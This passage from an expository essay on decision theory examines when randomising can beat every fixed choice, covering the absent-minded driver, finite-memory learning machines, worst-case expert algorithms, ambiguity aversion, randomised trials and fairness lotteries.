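| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best value of p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Even a fair coin is better than either plan without one.

She has to toss a coin separately at each exit. If she tosses once in the bar and follows that result at every exit, she either leaves at the first exit or ends up at the motel. If the probability of continuing is r, her expected value is r × 1 + (1−r) × 0 = r, which is never more than 1.

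The toss in the bar is a mixture of her two plans, so the result about mixtures applies to it. Tossing at each exit sometimes gets her home, which neither plan can do, so it is not a mixture of them. She takes the first exit with probability 1−p, gets home with probability p(1−p) and reaches the motel with probability p², and the last two are not linear in p. In a triangle with an outcome at each corner, the mixtures of her two plans lie along the edge between the first exit and the motel, while the lotteries from tossing at each exit form a curve that bends away from that edge towards home.

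Like the row player whose opponent learns her probabilities, the driver still maximises expected utility by choosing the best policy, with one policy for each value of p. She gains nothing by randomising between policies. If she tossed a coin in the bar to choose between p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, her expected utility would be about 1.29, midway between the expected utilities of the two policies.

### Mixed and behavioural strategies

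Tossing one coin in the bar is a mixed strategy, since the driver picks a complete plan at random before she sets off. Tossing at each exit is a behavioural strategy, a rule that picks an action afresh, with set probabilities, each time the player reaches a decision point. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, meaning she never forgets anything she knew or did earlier in the game, then for every mixed strategy she has a behavioural strategy that gives each possible ending the same probability, and vice versa.

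For example, suppose a walker will come to two forks, and she plans to go left at both with probability 0.6 and right at both with probability 0.4. She can get the same result by going left at the first fork with probability 0.6 and then going the same way at the second. To convert a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, she makes all her tosses before she leaves, one for each situation she might face, and follows the results.

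An agent must remember what she did for every mixed strategy to be convertible into an equivalent behavioural one. Suppose a woman hides a ring in one of two drawers in the morning, and a thief opens one drawer at noon. In the evening she has forgotten where she put the ring, and she opens one drawer. With a mixed strategy, she could toss a fair coin in the morning to choose one drawer for both hiding and looking, and she would find the ring half the time, whichever drawer the thief opened. If she tosses separately in the morning and the evening, she finds it only a quarter of the time, and no other behavioural strategy guarantees her more.

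But to carry out the mixed strategy, she must remember in the evening how the coin landed, which is equivalent to remembering the drawer. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) sets mixed strategies aside because they imply a form of memory.

Without that memory, the game has no Nash equilibrium. If the thief favours one drawer, she should always use the other, and he should then switch to it. If he is equally likely to open either, she does best by using the same drawer morning and evening, and he should then always open that one. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell and Kuhn with showing that imperfect recall can rule out a Nash equilibrium.

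The second conversion, from behavioural to mixed, fails if the same situation can arise twice on one journey, because a plan made in advance contains only one action for that situation. Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent in this position absent-minded. The driver is absent-minded, but the woman with the ring isn't, because she can tell morning from evening.

Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every pure strategy in a one-person decision problem only if the agent is absent-minded. The proof changes one probability at a time. If the agent never faces the same decision point twice, no probability it sets is multiplied by itself in the expected utility. Expected utility is therefore linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so the agent can move that probability to 0 or 1 without lowering expected utility. Doing this at every decision point gives a pure strategy at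 least as good as the original. The proof doesn't apply to the driver because she reaches the motel with probability p², which isn't linear in p.

Ordinary forgetting is therefore not enough to make randomising help. If the woman knew how likely the thief was to open each drawer, she would do best by always using the drawer he was less likely to open.

### Should the driver change her plan at an exit?

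The best policy is clear while the driver is still at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein found a puzzle in what she should think once she reaches an exit.

The puzzle is easiest to see when the driver doesn't randomise. She has planned never to leave, so she will pass both exits, and when she reaches one, it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 she gets by continuing. Yet she has learned nothing, since she always knew she would reach an exit. If she concludes that she leaves whenever she reaches an exit, she must be at the first one, so she ought to continue.

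The puzzle remains if she can toss coins. When she continues with probability 2/3, she reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. So at any exit she should think it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If she could now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, its value would be

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

where 4 − 3p is what she can expect if she is already at the second exit. This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. But a driver who made this change on every trip would average only 1 per trip. The only value of p that she would never want to revise in this way is 4/9, and its value from the bar is about 1.19.

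The figure of 0.6 comes from counting visits to exits. She could instead divide the probability of each trip equally among the exits on it, but Piccione and Rubinstein show that this method exposes an agent to a kind of money pump. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent faces a decision once or twice, and she can't tell the occasions apart. On each occasion, a dealer offers a bet that wins her $1.10 if there is only one occasion and costs her $1 if there are two. If she divides the probabilities, she gives each case a probability of ½ and accepts. She then wins $1.10 half the time and loses $1 twice the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents. If she counts visits, she gives the single occasion a probability of 1/3 and refuses.

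Oddly, though, counting visits makes the driver's policy seem to be worth 1.6 at an exit, when it is worth 4/3 from the bar. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry explain the difference in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) using the example of a passenger in a car that leaves the highway at each exit with probability ½. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the chance is 1/3, so the ticket gains about $3.33 on average.

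Both calculations are correct. A passenger who buys a ticket at every exit holds two tickets on every winning trip but only one on trips that end at the first exit, and she gains $5 per trip on average. The driver's policy looks better from an exit than it did from the bar because trips past both exits count twice in the calculation made at an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency between the plan and the decision at the exit. Their main claim is that a driver at one exit can decide only what she does there. She should expect the same reasoning to apply at the other exit, but she can't control what she does at it. So she should hold her behaviour at the other exit fixed at p = 2/3 and compare her two actions here:

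- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The actions are equally good, so she has no reason to stop using the coin. The earlier calculation favoured p = 1/3 because it assumed she could change what she does at both exits at once.

In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein call this assumption plausible but see nothing that forces us to accept it. They ask why the driver should think that a change of mind now would happen only once, when she will face exactly the same situation at the next exit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) connects the two ways of reasoning with causal and evidential decision theory. On the causal approach, continuing here doesn't change what she does at the other exit, while on the evidential approach it is a sign that she continues there too.

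Aumann, Hart and Perry's test also gives no answer if the driver has no coin. If her plan is never to leave, leaving once looks better, with an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1. If her plan is always to leave, she knows she is at the first exit, and continuing once would get her home. Neither pure strategy passes the test, even though never leaving is clearly better than always leaving. Wei Dai makes this objection in the blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* and asks why the driver doesn't work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out. That works with or without a coin, but Dai finds it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it doesn't use the probability that she is at the first exit.

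This disagreement doesn't affect the case for randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein agree with their critics that the driver should commit in advance to continuing with probability 2/3. The two sides disagree about whether a driver who reconsiders at an exit would reach the same answer.

### Two copies with the same instructions

An absent-minded agent is much like several agents who share one set of instructions. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, suggest imagining a player who sends two proxies into a game. Both proxies have the same strategy, and neither knows whether the other has arrived.

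Suppose someone makes an exact copy of an agent, puts the two in identical rooms and asks each to output 0 or 1. They win a prize if their outputs differ. Under any deterministic rule, they give the same output and never win. If each independently outputs 1 with probability q, they win with probability 2q(1−q), which reaches its maximum of ½ when q is ½.

The coins help only because they can land differently in the two rooms. A single coin tossed before the copying would be useless, since both copies would remember the same result. A pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value, would also fail if both copies ran the same one from the same starting value.

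Any other known difference between the rooms would be better. If one door were red and the other blue, the rule "output 1 if the door is red" would win every time. The driver could also do better if she could tell her two selves apart. Itzhak Gilboa treats her as two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit. If one always leaves and the other always continues, they get home half the time and average 2, which is more than the 4/3 the driver can get with her coin. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that she can't do this in the original problem, where she has to follow the same rule at both exits.

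### Randomising in place of memory

Few people forget whether they have just passed an exit, but Icard argues that the driver is a special case of a common problem. Every real agent has a finite memory and receives far more information than it can store. He thinks this can justify randomising even for an agent that can work out the best policy effortlessly.

One of his examples is a motorist who will come to 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each one there is a 10 per cent chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket would lose her 20 units of utility. Stopping wears out the car, and each stop does more damage than the last, so K stops lose her 1.1ᴷ units in total. With a good memory, she would stop 32 times and skip three signs, for an expected loss of about 27.1 units.

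If she can't remember what she did at earlier signs, she can't carry out this plan. Her loss is 28.1 if she always stops and about 71 if she always skips. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers her expected loss to about 27.4, so randomising removes most of the extra loss caused by forgetting.

In Icard's main example, an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, and has to guess which. The two biases are equally likely at the start. With enough memory the agent could count the tails, but it can store only its current guess. It is therefore a machine with two states, "99" and "90", and each toss can move it from one to the other.

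The deterministic machine that Icard describes starts in state 99, switches to 90 the first time it sees tails and stays there. This works for a while, because tails is ten times as likely with the 90 per cent coin. But the 99 per cent coin will also land tails eventually, and the machine's guess is then permanently wrong.

The randomised machine also switches to 90 whenever it sees tails. But each time it sees heads in state 90, it returns to 99 with a probability of about 3 per cent. The two machines have these chances of being right:

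| Tosses seen | Deterministic machine | Randomised machine |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85% | 80% |
| 50 | 80% | 78% |
| 100 | 68% | 77% |
| 200 | 57% | 77% |
| 500 | 50% | 77% |

The small chance of returning lets the machine wait for about 30 heads, on average, before it goes back to state 99, even though it doesn't have enough memory to count them. With the 99 per cent coin, it stays in state 99 for about 100 tosses at a time and in state 90 for about 30. With the 90 per cent coin, it stays in state 99 for about 10 tosses and in state 90 for about 33. It is therefore correct about 77 per cent of the time with either coin.

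The deterministic machine is ahead for roughly the first 58 tosses, so the randomised machine is better only if the agent expects to see more than that. A different deterministic machine, which guesses 99 after heads and 90 after tails, would never fall to chance but would be right only 54.5 per cent of the time.

The agent also could not reach 77 per cent in the long run by choosing a deterministic two-state machine at random before the tosses begin, because such a mixture is never better than the best machine in it. Kuhn's theorem would normally let us replace the randomised machine with a mixture of deterministic ones, but here those machines would need more than two states.

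The 77 per cent figure comes from a general result in Hellman and Cover (1970), *Learning with Finite Memory*. For two equally likely hypotheses and a machine with m states, the long-run probability of error can be brought as close as we like to

1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

and no machine of that size can do better. The number γ measures how informative a single toss can be. Heads is 1.1 times as likely with the 99 per cent coin as with the other, and tails is 0.1 times as likely, so γ is 1.1/0.1 = 11. With two states the lowest error is 23.2 per cent, and a third state would reduce it to 8.3 per cent. Machines that come close to the limit generally have to randomise.

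In *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (1971), Hellman and Cover proved that there is no upper limit, across all problems, on how much memory randomising can save. For any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic machine with that many states does hardly better than chance, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right.

But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that randomising saves only a bounded amount of memory on any one problem. For each problem, some fixed number of extra bits lets a deterministic machine do better than the best randomised machine, however much memory the randomised machine has. If that number is ten, an agent with a thousand bits loses the equivalent of at most about 1 per cent of its memory by not randomising, whereas an agent with one bit would need eleven to be sure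 of catching up.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes claimed that any randomised method has a better alternative that doesn't randomise but requires more thinking. More thinking wouldn't help the two-state machine, because its designer has already worked out the best possible rule. According to Hellman's result, the machine needs more memory.

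## Why do worst-case guarantees favour randomising?

Jaynes's claim that some method without randomness always "yields better results", which Icard quotes from *Probability Theory* (2003), is easier to defend for an agent with all the memory it needs. Yudkowsky defends the same view in *Worse Than Random*, with the slogan "randomness hath no power". His main example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A burglar who enters 0-0-0-0 every time will almost certainly never open it. A second burglar, who enters a random combination each time, will need 160,000 tries on average. The second does better only because the first ignores what he learned from his first failure. A third burglar, who used that knowledge fully, would work through the combinations in order, taking about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. If the combination changed at random every second, there would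 be nothing to learn and all three burglars would have the same chance on every try, so Jaynes should have said "at least as good" rather than "better".

Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who knows enough to see that a fixed method is stupid can use the same knowledge to design a better fixed method. He thinks added noise often hides a mistake. Suppose a learning program sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones, and predicts that 90 per cent of future cards will be blue. Its programmer could bring the prediction down to 70 per cent by shuffling in random cards, but the program would still react too strongly to each card, and the extra cards could hide a pattern, such as seven blues followed by three reds.

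He allows two exceptions: when an adversary is trying to predict the agent, and when using all one's knowledge would take more computing than it saves.

The result about mixtures applies here too if the agent has a prior, meaning a probability for every state the world might be in. Computer scientists often use no prior and judge a method by how well it does on its worst input.

### Two experts and the worst sequence

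Suppose a forecaster has to guess 0 or 1 in each of T rounds and learns the right answer after each guess. She can consult two experts, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1.

If her method is deterministic, we can work out her guess in each round and make the right answer the opposite, so she is wrong in all T rounds. A guarantee that covers all sequences of answers has to cover this one, even if nobody is choosing the answers to defeat her. Yet exactly one of the two experts is wrong in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes.

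If she tosses a fair coin in every round, she makes T/2 mistakes on average, whatever the sequence. Over 100 rounds, any deterministic method makes 100 mistakes in the worst case, while the coin makes 50 on average.

This doesn't contradict the result about mixtures. If she thinks all sequences are equally likely, every deterministic method also makes T/2 mistakes on average, and for any other prior, some deterministic method does at least as well as the coin. But the coin averages T/2 mistakes on every sequence, so she can rely on that average without a prior. The "worst case" here is the worst sequence, with mistakes averaged over the coin tosses, so she could still be unlucky and guess wrong every time.

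### Weighted majority

With more experts, the forecaster can learn whom to trust. In *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, Blum describes a simple method for predicting rain from the advice of n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each day the forecaster makes the prediction backed by more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, the forecaster makes at most 2.41(m + log₂n). The proof uses the experts' total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so halving that part reduces the total to at most three quarters of its previous value. After M mistakes, the total is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. It is also at least (1/2)ᵐ, the weight of the best expert. Solving (1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ for M gives the bound.

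In the randomised version, she picks one expert each day, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that expert. She also multiplies the weight of each mistaken expert by a number β that she can choose. Her average number of mistakes is then at most

(m ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β)

The table shows the guarantees for 16 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes:

| Method | Guarantee | Mistakes at most |
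|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 2.41(m + log₂n) | 250 |
| Random choice, β = 1/2 | 1.39m + 2 ln n | 144 on average |
| Random choice, β = 3/4 | 1.15m + 4 ln n | 126 on average |

Blum explains that randomising "dilutes the worst case". Suppose 51 per cent of the weight is on rain and the day is dry. The vote makes one mistake, while the random choice makes 0.51 of a mistake on average. If 10 per cent of the weight is on rain and the day is dry, the vote makes no mistake and the random choice makes 0.1 of a mistake on average. The random choice therefore does better than the vote when the majority is wrong, but worse when it is right.

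In his post on the weighted majority algorithm, Yudkowsky points out that the bound for the vote assumes an extremely unfavourable world. Whenever the majority is wrong, it is wrong by the narrowest margin, and the forecaster learns nothing on the days she is right. He predicts that the vote will do better on ordinary problems, and a commenter who simulated independent experts found that it did.

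He also objects that comparing two upper bounds proves little, because someone might find a better proof for the method with the higher bound. This is a fair warning in general, but here a better proof couldn't close the gap. The example with two simple experts shows that a deterministic forecaster can make at least twice as many mistakes as the best expert, so no proof could bring the factor of 2.41 below 2. Randomising brings the factor as close to 1 as we like, though with a larger added term. We can infer little from this gap about how the methods perform on a typical problem.

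The randomised guarantee also depends on keeping the coin tosses secret. Yudkowsky notes that an adversary with a copy of the random numbers can make the forecaster wrong every time. So she has to believe at least that today's weather doesn't depend on her next toss. But it is much easier to be confident of that than of a prior over every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

### Replies from computer science

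In the comments on that post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that randomness never helps once we fix a probability distribution over the inputs. He defended worst-case analysis by arguing that programmers usually don't know the distribution.

His first example was a string of n bits, of which either a third or two thirds are 1s. A small random sample will almost certainly reveal which, but a deterministic method may have to inspect more than two thirds of the string. Another commenter objected that the two methods perform different tasks, because only the deterministic one is certain to be right.

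Aaronson then changed the example so that exactly a quarter of the bits are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half. Finding a single 1 settles the question for certain. A deterministic method may have to inspect n/4 + 1 bits, or 250,001 in a string of a million. A method that inspects bits at random finds a 1 with probability 1/4 each time, so it needs about four inspections on average, whatever the string.

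An agent who thought the 1s were scattered evenly through their half could do as well without a coin, by inspecting the two halves alternately in a fixed order. But if she were wrong, she might need hundreds of thousands of looks.

Unfavourable inputs can be common even when nobody chooses them. One way to sort a list is to take its first item, divide the others into those that come before it and those that come after, and repeat the process on each part. Lists that are already sorted are common, and sorting one of 1,000 items this way takes 499,500 comparisons, because every division leaves one part empty. Picking the dividing item at random reduces this to about 11,000 on average. A commenter offered a general reason why bad inputs are common: simple programs tend to have simple worst inputs, and simple patterns are more likely than most.

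That reason should appeal to someone with a prior, but it doesn't show that chance itself is valuable. Yudkowsky points out that pseudorandom numbers, which a deterministic program produces, work as well as real noise for this kind of purpose. The program needs choices that don't match any pattern in its inputs.

In *The Power of Noise*, Jacob Steinhardt calls the argument about priors "pretty iron-clad" but asks whether agents should always reason from a prior. He thinks it is wrong to dismiss adversaries as imaginary superintelligences, because someone losing at rock, paper, scissors to a slightly better player can stop losing on average by randomising.

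He also argues from software engineering. Programmers build large systems out of parts, and each part should work on any input that meets its specification. If a part works well only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, nobody can check that requirement by looking at a single input. Every part that supplies those inputs must also preserve the distribution, so the requirement spreads through the system. A guarantee that holds for all inputs avoids both problems.

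In another of his examples, a seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They agree that the buyer will pay $450 for a 50 per cent chance of getting the item, and each gains $50 on average. The lottery is useful because two people have to agree on it. The buyer would rather pay $450 and get the item for certain, and the seller would rather take the $450 and keep the item, so neither ranks the lottery above both of the deals it mixes.

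Steinhardt adds that nobody knows whether randomising makes more problems solvable in a reasonable time. This is the question of whether P equals BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. BPP is the corresponding class for programs that make random choices and are very probably right on every input. Most researchers expect the two classes to be equal, but even then, removing the randomness might make a program considerably slower.

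Steinhardt's examples make a good case for not always reasoning from a prior, but they don't show that an agent who has a prior, and can work out what it implies, would gain by randomising.

### Acting before there is a prior

Icard thinks many of the familiar cases for randomising arise because an agent has to act before it has formed a prior. A penalty kicker, for example, has no time to work out a plan that reliably beats the even chance a coin gives him. If the coin is the best option he has found when time runs out, he should use it, even though more thought might have led him to choose a side. Jaynes could agree, since he said that the better method requires more thinking than randomising does.

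Icard also states a condition that any case for a strict preference for randomising must meet. Let V(A) be the value of option A on some way of scoring options. If

V(pA + (1−p)B) ≤ pV(A) + (1−p)V(B)

for all options and probabilities, no mixture can be better than the best option in it. Expected utility satisfies this with an equals sign. A score based on the worst case can violate it, because A and B may do badly in different circumstances.

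### An urn of unknown composition

An urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent has no idea how many there are of each. She can bet on either colour, and winning is worth 1. Under maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, an agent has a set of probability distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If her set includes every composition of the urn, the coin comes out best:

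| Option | All black | Half and half | All red | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a fair coin pick the bet | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The preference doesn't depend on such extreme caution. If she were sure the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls, each bet would be worth 0.4 and the coin would still be worth 0.5. But an expected utility agent has a single probability q for red, so one of the bets is worth at least as much as the coin.

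Many people avoid unknown probabilities. Suppose a second urn is known to contain 49 white balls and 51 of another colour. Someone who would rather bet on white than on either red or black can't have a single probability q for red, because both q and the probability of black, 1−q, would have to be below 0.49. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, defended such choices as "deliberate and orderly", even though they break Savage's axioms. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe this aversion as ubiquitous in the real world.

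Howard Raiffa, who defended Savage's theory, replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that tossing a coin removes the problem. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is better than the 49 per cent chance from betting on white. Betting on white is therefore dominated for anyone with a coin. Once coin tosses are allowed, Wald's theorem implies that every undominated choice is best for some prior. For an agent who thinks red and black equally likely, tossing the coin ties for best with betting on either colour.

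### Before or after the ball

Raiffa's calculation takes the average over the coin separately for each composition, and only then looks for the worst composition. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, distinguish this from a coin that lands before the uncertain state is settled. If q again stands for the chance of red, the two calculations are:

- Coin after the state: the lowest value of ½q + ½(1−q), which is ½.
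- Coin before the state: ½ × the lowest value of q + ½ × the lowest value of (1−q), which is 0.

In the second case, the toss leaves the agent with a bet on red or a bet on black, each worth 0 to her, so it gives her no protection.

The chance of winning is the same in both cases, whatever the urn contains. The calculations differ only in whether she looks for the worst composition before or after averaging over the coin. If she tosses a coin at home and then fills in a betting slip, finding the worst composition for each bet and then averaging seems to fit. If she hands in a slip that reads "red on heads, black on tails" and the organiser tosses the coin after drawing the ball, averaging first seems to fit. Raiffa would see no difference between these arrangements. But a maxmin agent who agrees with him must value the early toss at ½ too, and so prefer it to either bet it could leave her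 with.

Akita and Nakamura think that some people dislike tossing the coin early. Suppose someone can bet on the temperature in Athens or Beijing but knows little about either city. If she tosses a coin first, she has to think about both cities, yet she still ends up betting on only one.

In their model, an agent can adjust her view of the uncertainty to suit the option, sometimes at a cost. In one of their examples, which fits the urn, she can adopt any range of width ½ for the chance of red, from 0–½ up to ½–1, at no cost. She adopts ½–1 for a bet on red and 0–½ for a bet on black, so each bet is worth ½. With an early coin, she must use one range for both bets, and the toss is worth only ¼ whichever range she adopts, so she would rather choose either colour outright. Few experiments have separated the two kinds of coin, so there is little evidence about how many people have this preference.

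### The axiom that maxmin gives up

A maxmin agent who prefers the late coin violates independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with a weaker axiom, certainty independence, which applies only when both options are mixed with the same act and that act has the same value in every state.

We can see the difference in the earlier proof that no mixture is better than everything in it. Let M be the late coin, which is worth ½ whatever the urn contains. The proof starts with M on both branches of a toss and replaces it on one branch with the bet on red. The value falls from ½ to ¼, as the proof requires. The proof then replaces M on the other branch with the bet on black. She likes that bet less than M, so by independence the value should fall again, but it rises from ¼ to ½ because black wins in exactly the compositions where red loses.

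A defender of independence will say that tossing a coin to choose between the tickets is not a real hedge. Holding both tickets would guarantee a win, but the coin gives the agent only one, and the other can't help her. A maxmin agent can reply that she cares about knowing her chance of winning, and that the coin makes it exactly one half. The axiom alone doesn't settle which of them is right.

Coherence arguments try to show that her preference would leave her worse off. Suppose she values the early coin at ½, and can either take a sure payment worth 0.3 or toss the coin and bet. She tosses. Whichever way the coin lands, she holds a bet on one colour, which is worth 0 to her, so she sells it to a dealer for 0.2, less than the 0.3 she could have had. Akita and Nakamura describe the underlying pattern as dynamically inconsistent, because she prefers tossing between two bets to a third option,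 but then prefers that option to whichever bet she gets.

If she foresees the sale, she can take the 0.3 at the start. She could also stick to her plan and refuse to sell, though the usual reply is that she would then be acting against her present preference. An agent who values the early coin at 0 avoids this difficulty by taking the 0.3 straight away.

The late coin is safe as long as nobody can make her an offer between the toss and the drawing of the ball. If she sees how the coin landed before she sees the ball, she again holds a bet on one colour and will sell it cheaply. Like the player who needs a black-box strategy, she has to arrange for someone else to carry out the draw. The argument is therefore much weaker against an agent with this preference who can hand over the whole decision than against one who remains free to reconsider.

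### Randomised experiments

Scientists face this problem in practice when they decide who will receive a treatment. On Savage's view, an experimenter may draw lots only between equally informative assignments, as in the earlier case with four participants. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought that the possible influences on a result were too numerous for her ever to list. Steinhardt makes a similar point about a trial of a job training scheme. An experimenter who relies on a model of every other influence on earnings has to pretend to know things that the trial is meant to find out.

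Icard uses a distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. In an experiment to prove, the experimenter has to convince someone else, such as a government agency, who knows how she assigned the treatment and may look for faults in the assignment. He cites Bayesian arguments for randomising in this situation, including one by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2017).

Suppose a researcher will treat 50 of 100 patients, and 50 of the 100 have a hidden trait that speeds recovery. For any fixed assignment, a sceptic can imagine that the patients with the trait are exactly the ones she treated. If she draws the names at random, the sceptic has to say which patients have the trait without knowing the draw. Whichever 50 he names, only about one draw in 8,300 will put 35 or more of them in the same group, treated or untreated.

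As with the coin and the urn, this guarantee holds only before the draw. Afterwards, the list of treated patients is fixed, and the sceptic can again imagine a trait that matches it. He will be convinced only if he judges the experiment by how the experimenter made the list. She may find this hard to do herself if she sees that most of the older patients are in one group. If she expects age to affect recovery, she has good reason to draw again.

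## Can it be rational to prefer a coin toss to either outcome?

A hospital has one dose of a drug, and two patients need it equally. The doctor would rather toss a fair coin than give the dose to either patient directly, because she thinks the toss is fairer. Nobody is trying to predict her, she will remember how the coin landed, and she knows the odds exactly, so she isn't tossing the coin to outwit an opponent, make up for a bad memory or hedge against unknown probabilities. If we describe the outcomes only by who gets the dose, she ranks a mixture above both of the options in it, which violates independence.

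Economists have discussed such cases since the 1960s, in response to a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every member of a society maximises expected utility, that society's own preferences also satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society adopts any preference all its members share. The theorem says that society's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose the dose is worth 1 to the patient who gets it, the other patient gets 0, and the weights are equal. Giving the dose to either patient produces a total of 1 + 0 = 1. The toss gives each patient an expected utility of ½, for a total of ½ + ½ = 1, so society has no reason to prefer the toss.

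Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that society should prefer the toss because it gives both patients a chance, while a direct gift gives one of them none. He was willing to accept the sure-thing principle for a person's own choices, but he thought society could also care about how it reaches a result.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the toss doesn't cure anyone. One patient still goes without the drug and is just as ill as if there had been no toss. The patients also don't both prefer the toss to a direct gift, since the one who would have received the gift loses half her chance. Diamond's objection therefore depends on whether it matters that the loser had a chance. A doctor who thinks it does should be willing to give up some of the drug's benefit to provide that chance. If tossing took so long that the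 drug lost 1 per cent of its effect, the total would fall to 0.99. She shouldn't toss under Harsanyi's rule, but she might toss anyway.

### The child who asks for another toss

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives a similar example. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but prefers a fair coin toss to either. Before she tosses, Benjamin gets her to confirm in writing that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. When the coin favours Abigail, Benjamin produces the note and asks for another toss.

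If the mother still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, she should agree to toss again. But Benjamin can keep asking until he wins, so a mother who always agreed would be certain to give him the treat eventually. Her preference for a fair procedure would then lead to an entirely unfair one. Machina expects her to tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, who writes about the theory of rational agents, has proposed a general rule that favours tosses like these. He treats an agent as a group of sub-agents, which could be the two members of a couple or one person's competing wishes. Each sub-agent has a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A geometrically rational agent ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric average of the sub-agents' expected utilities:

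G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ

An expected utility agent is the special case in which one sub-agent has all the weight.

With two sub-agents of equal weight, the score is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. Suppose one of them values only option A, at 1, and the other values only option B, at 1. A coin that selects A with probability p gives them expected utilities of p and 1−p, so it scores √(p(1−p)):

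| Probability of A | Ordinary average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that used the ordinary average would be indifferent between all these coins, like Harsanyi's society. The geometrically rational agent likes the fair coin best, and prefers even a heavily biased coin to getting either option for certain. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the best coin would select A with probability 0.7, so each sub-agent would get a chance equal to its weight.

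The preference for tossing is so strong here because the score falls to 0 if either sub-agent has no chance of getting its option. If each sub-agent valued the other's option at 0.5 instead of 0, a certain option would score 0.71 and a fair coin 0.75. The choice of zero point therefore affects what a geometrically rational agent does, whereas adding a constant to every utility doesn't change an expected utility agent's choices.

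The order of the averages matters too. Garrabrant's rule first averages over the coin for each sub-agent, then takes the geometric average across the sub-agents. Some gamblers instead take the geometric average over the results of a bet. They reject a bet with an even chance of multiplying their wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. Their rule is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so it satisfies independence and never ranks a toss above the better of two options.

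Garrabrant's main example is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California. He would like that much better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to take the job if the offer comes. If it doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because Bob has already had a large chance of getting what he wants most.

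We can fit numbers to the story. Let California be worth 1 to Bob and 0.4 to Alice:

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta to Boston when each comes with the same chance of ending up in California instead. This violates independence, although the chance comes from an employer and not from a coin they toss themselves.

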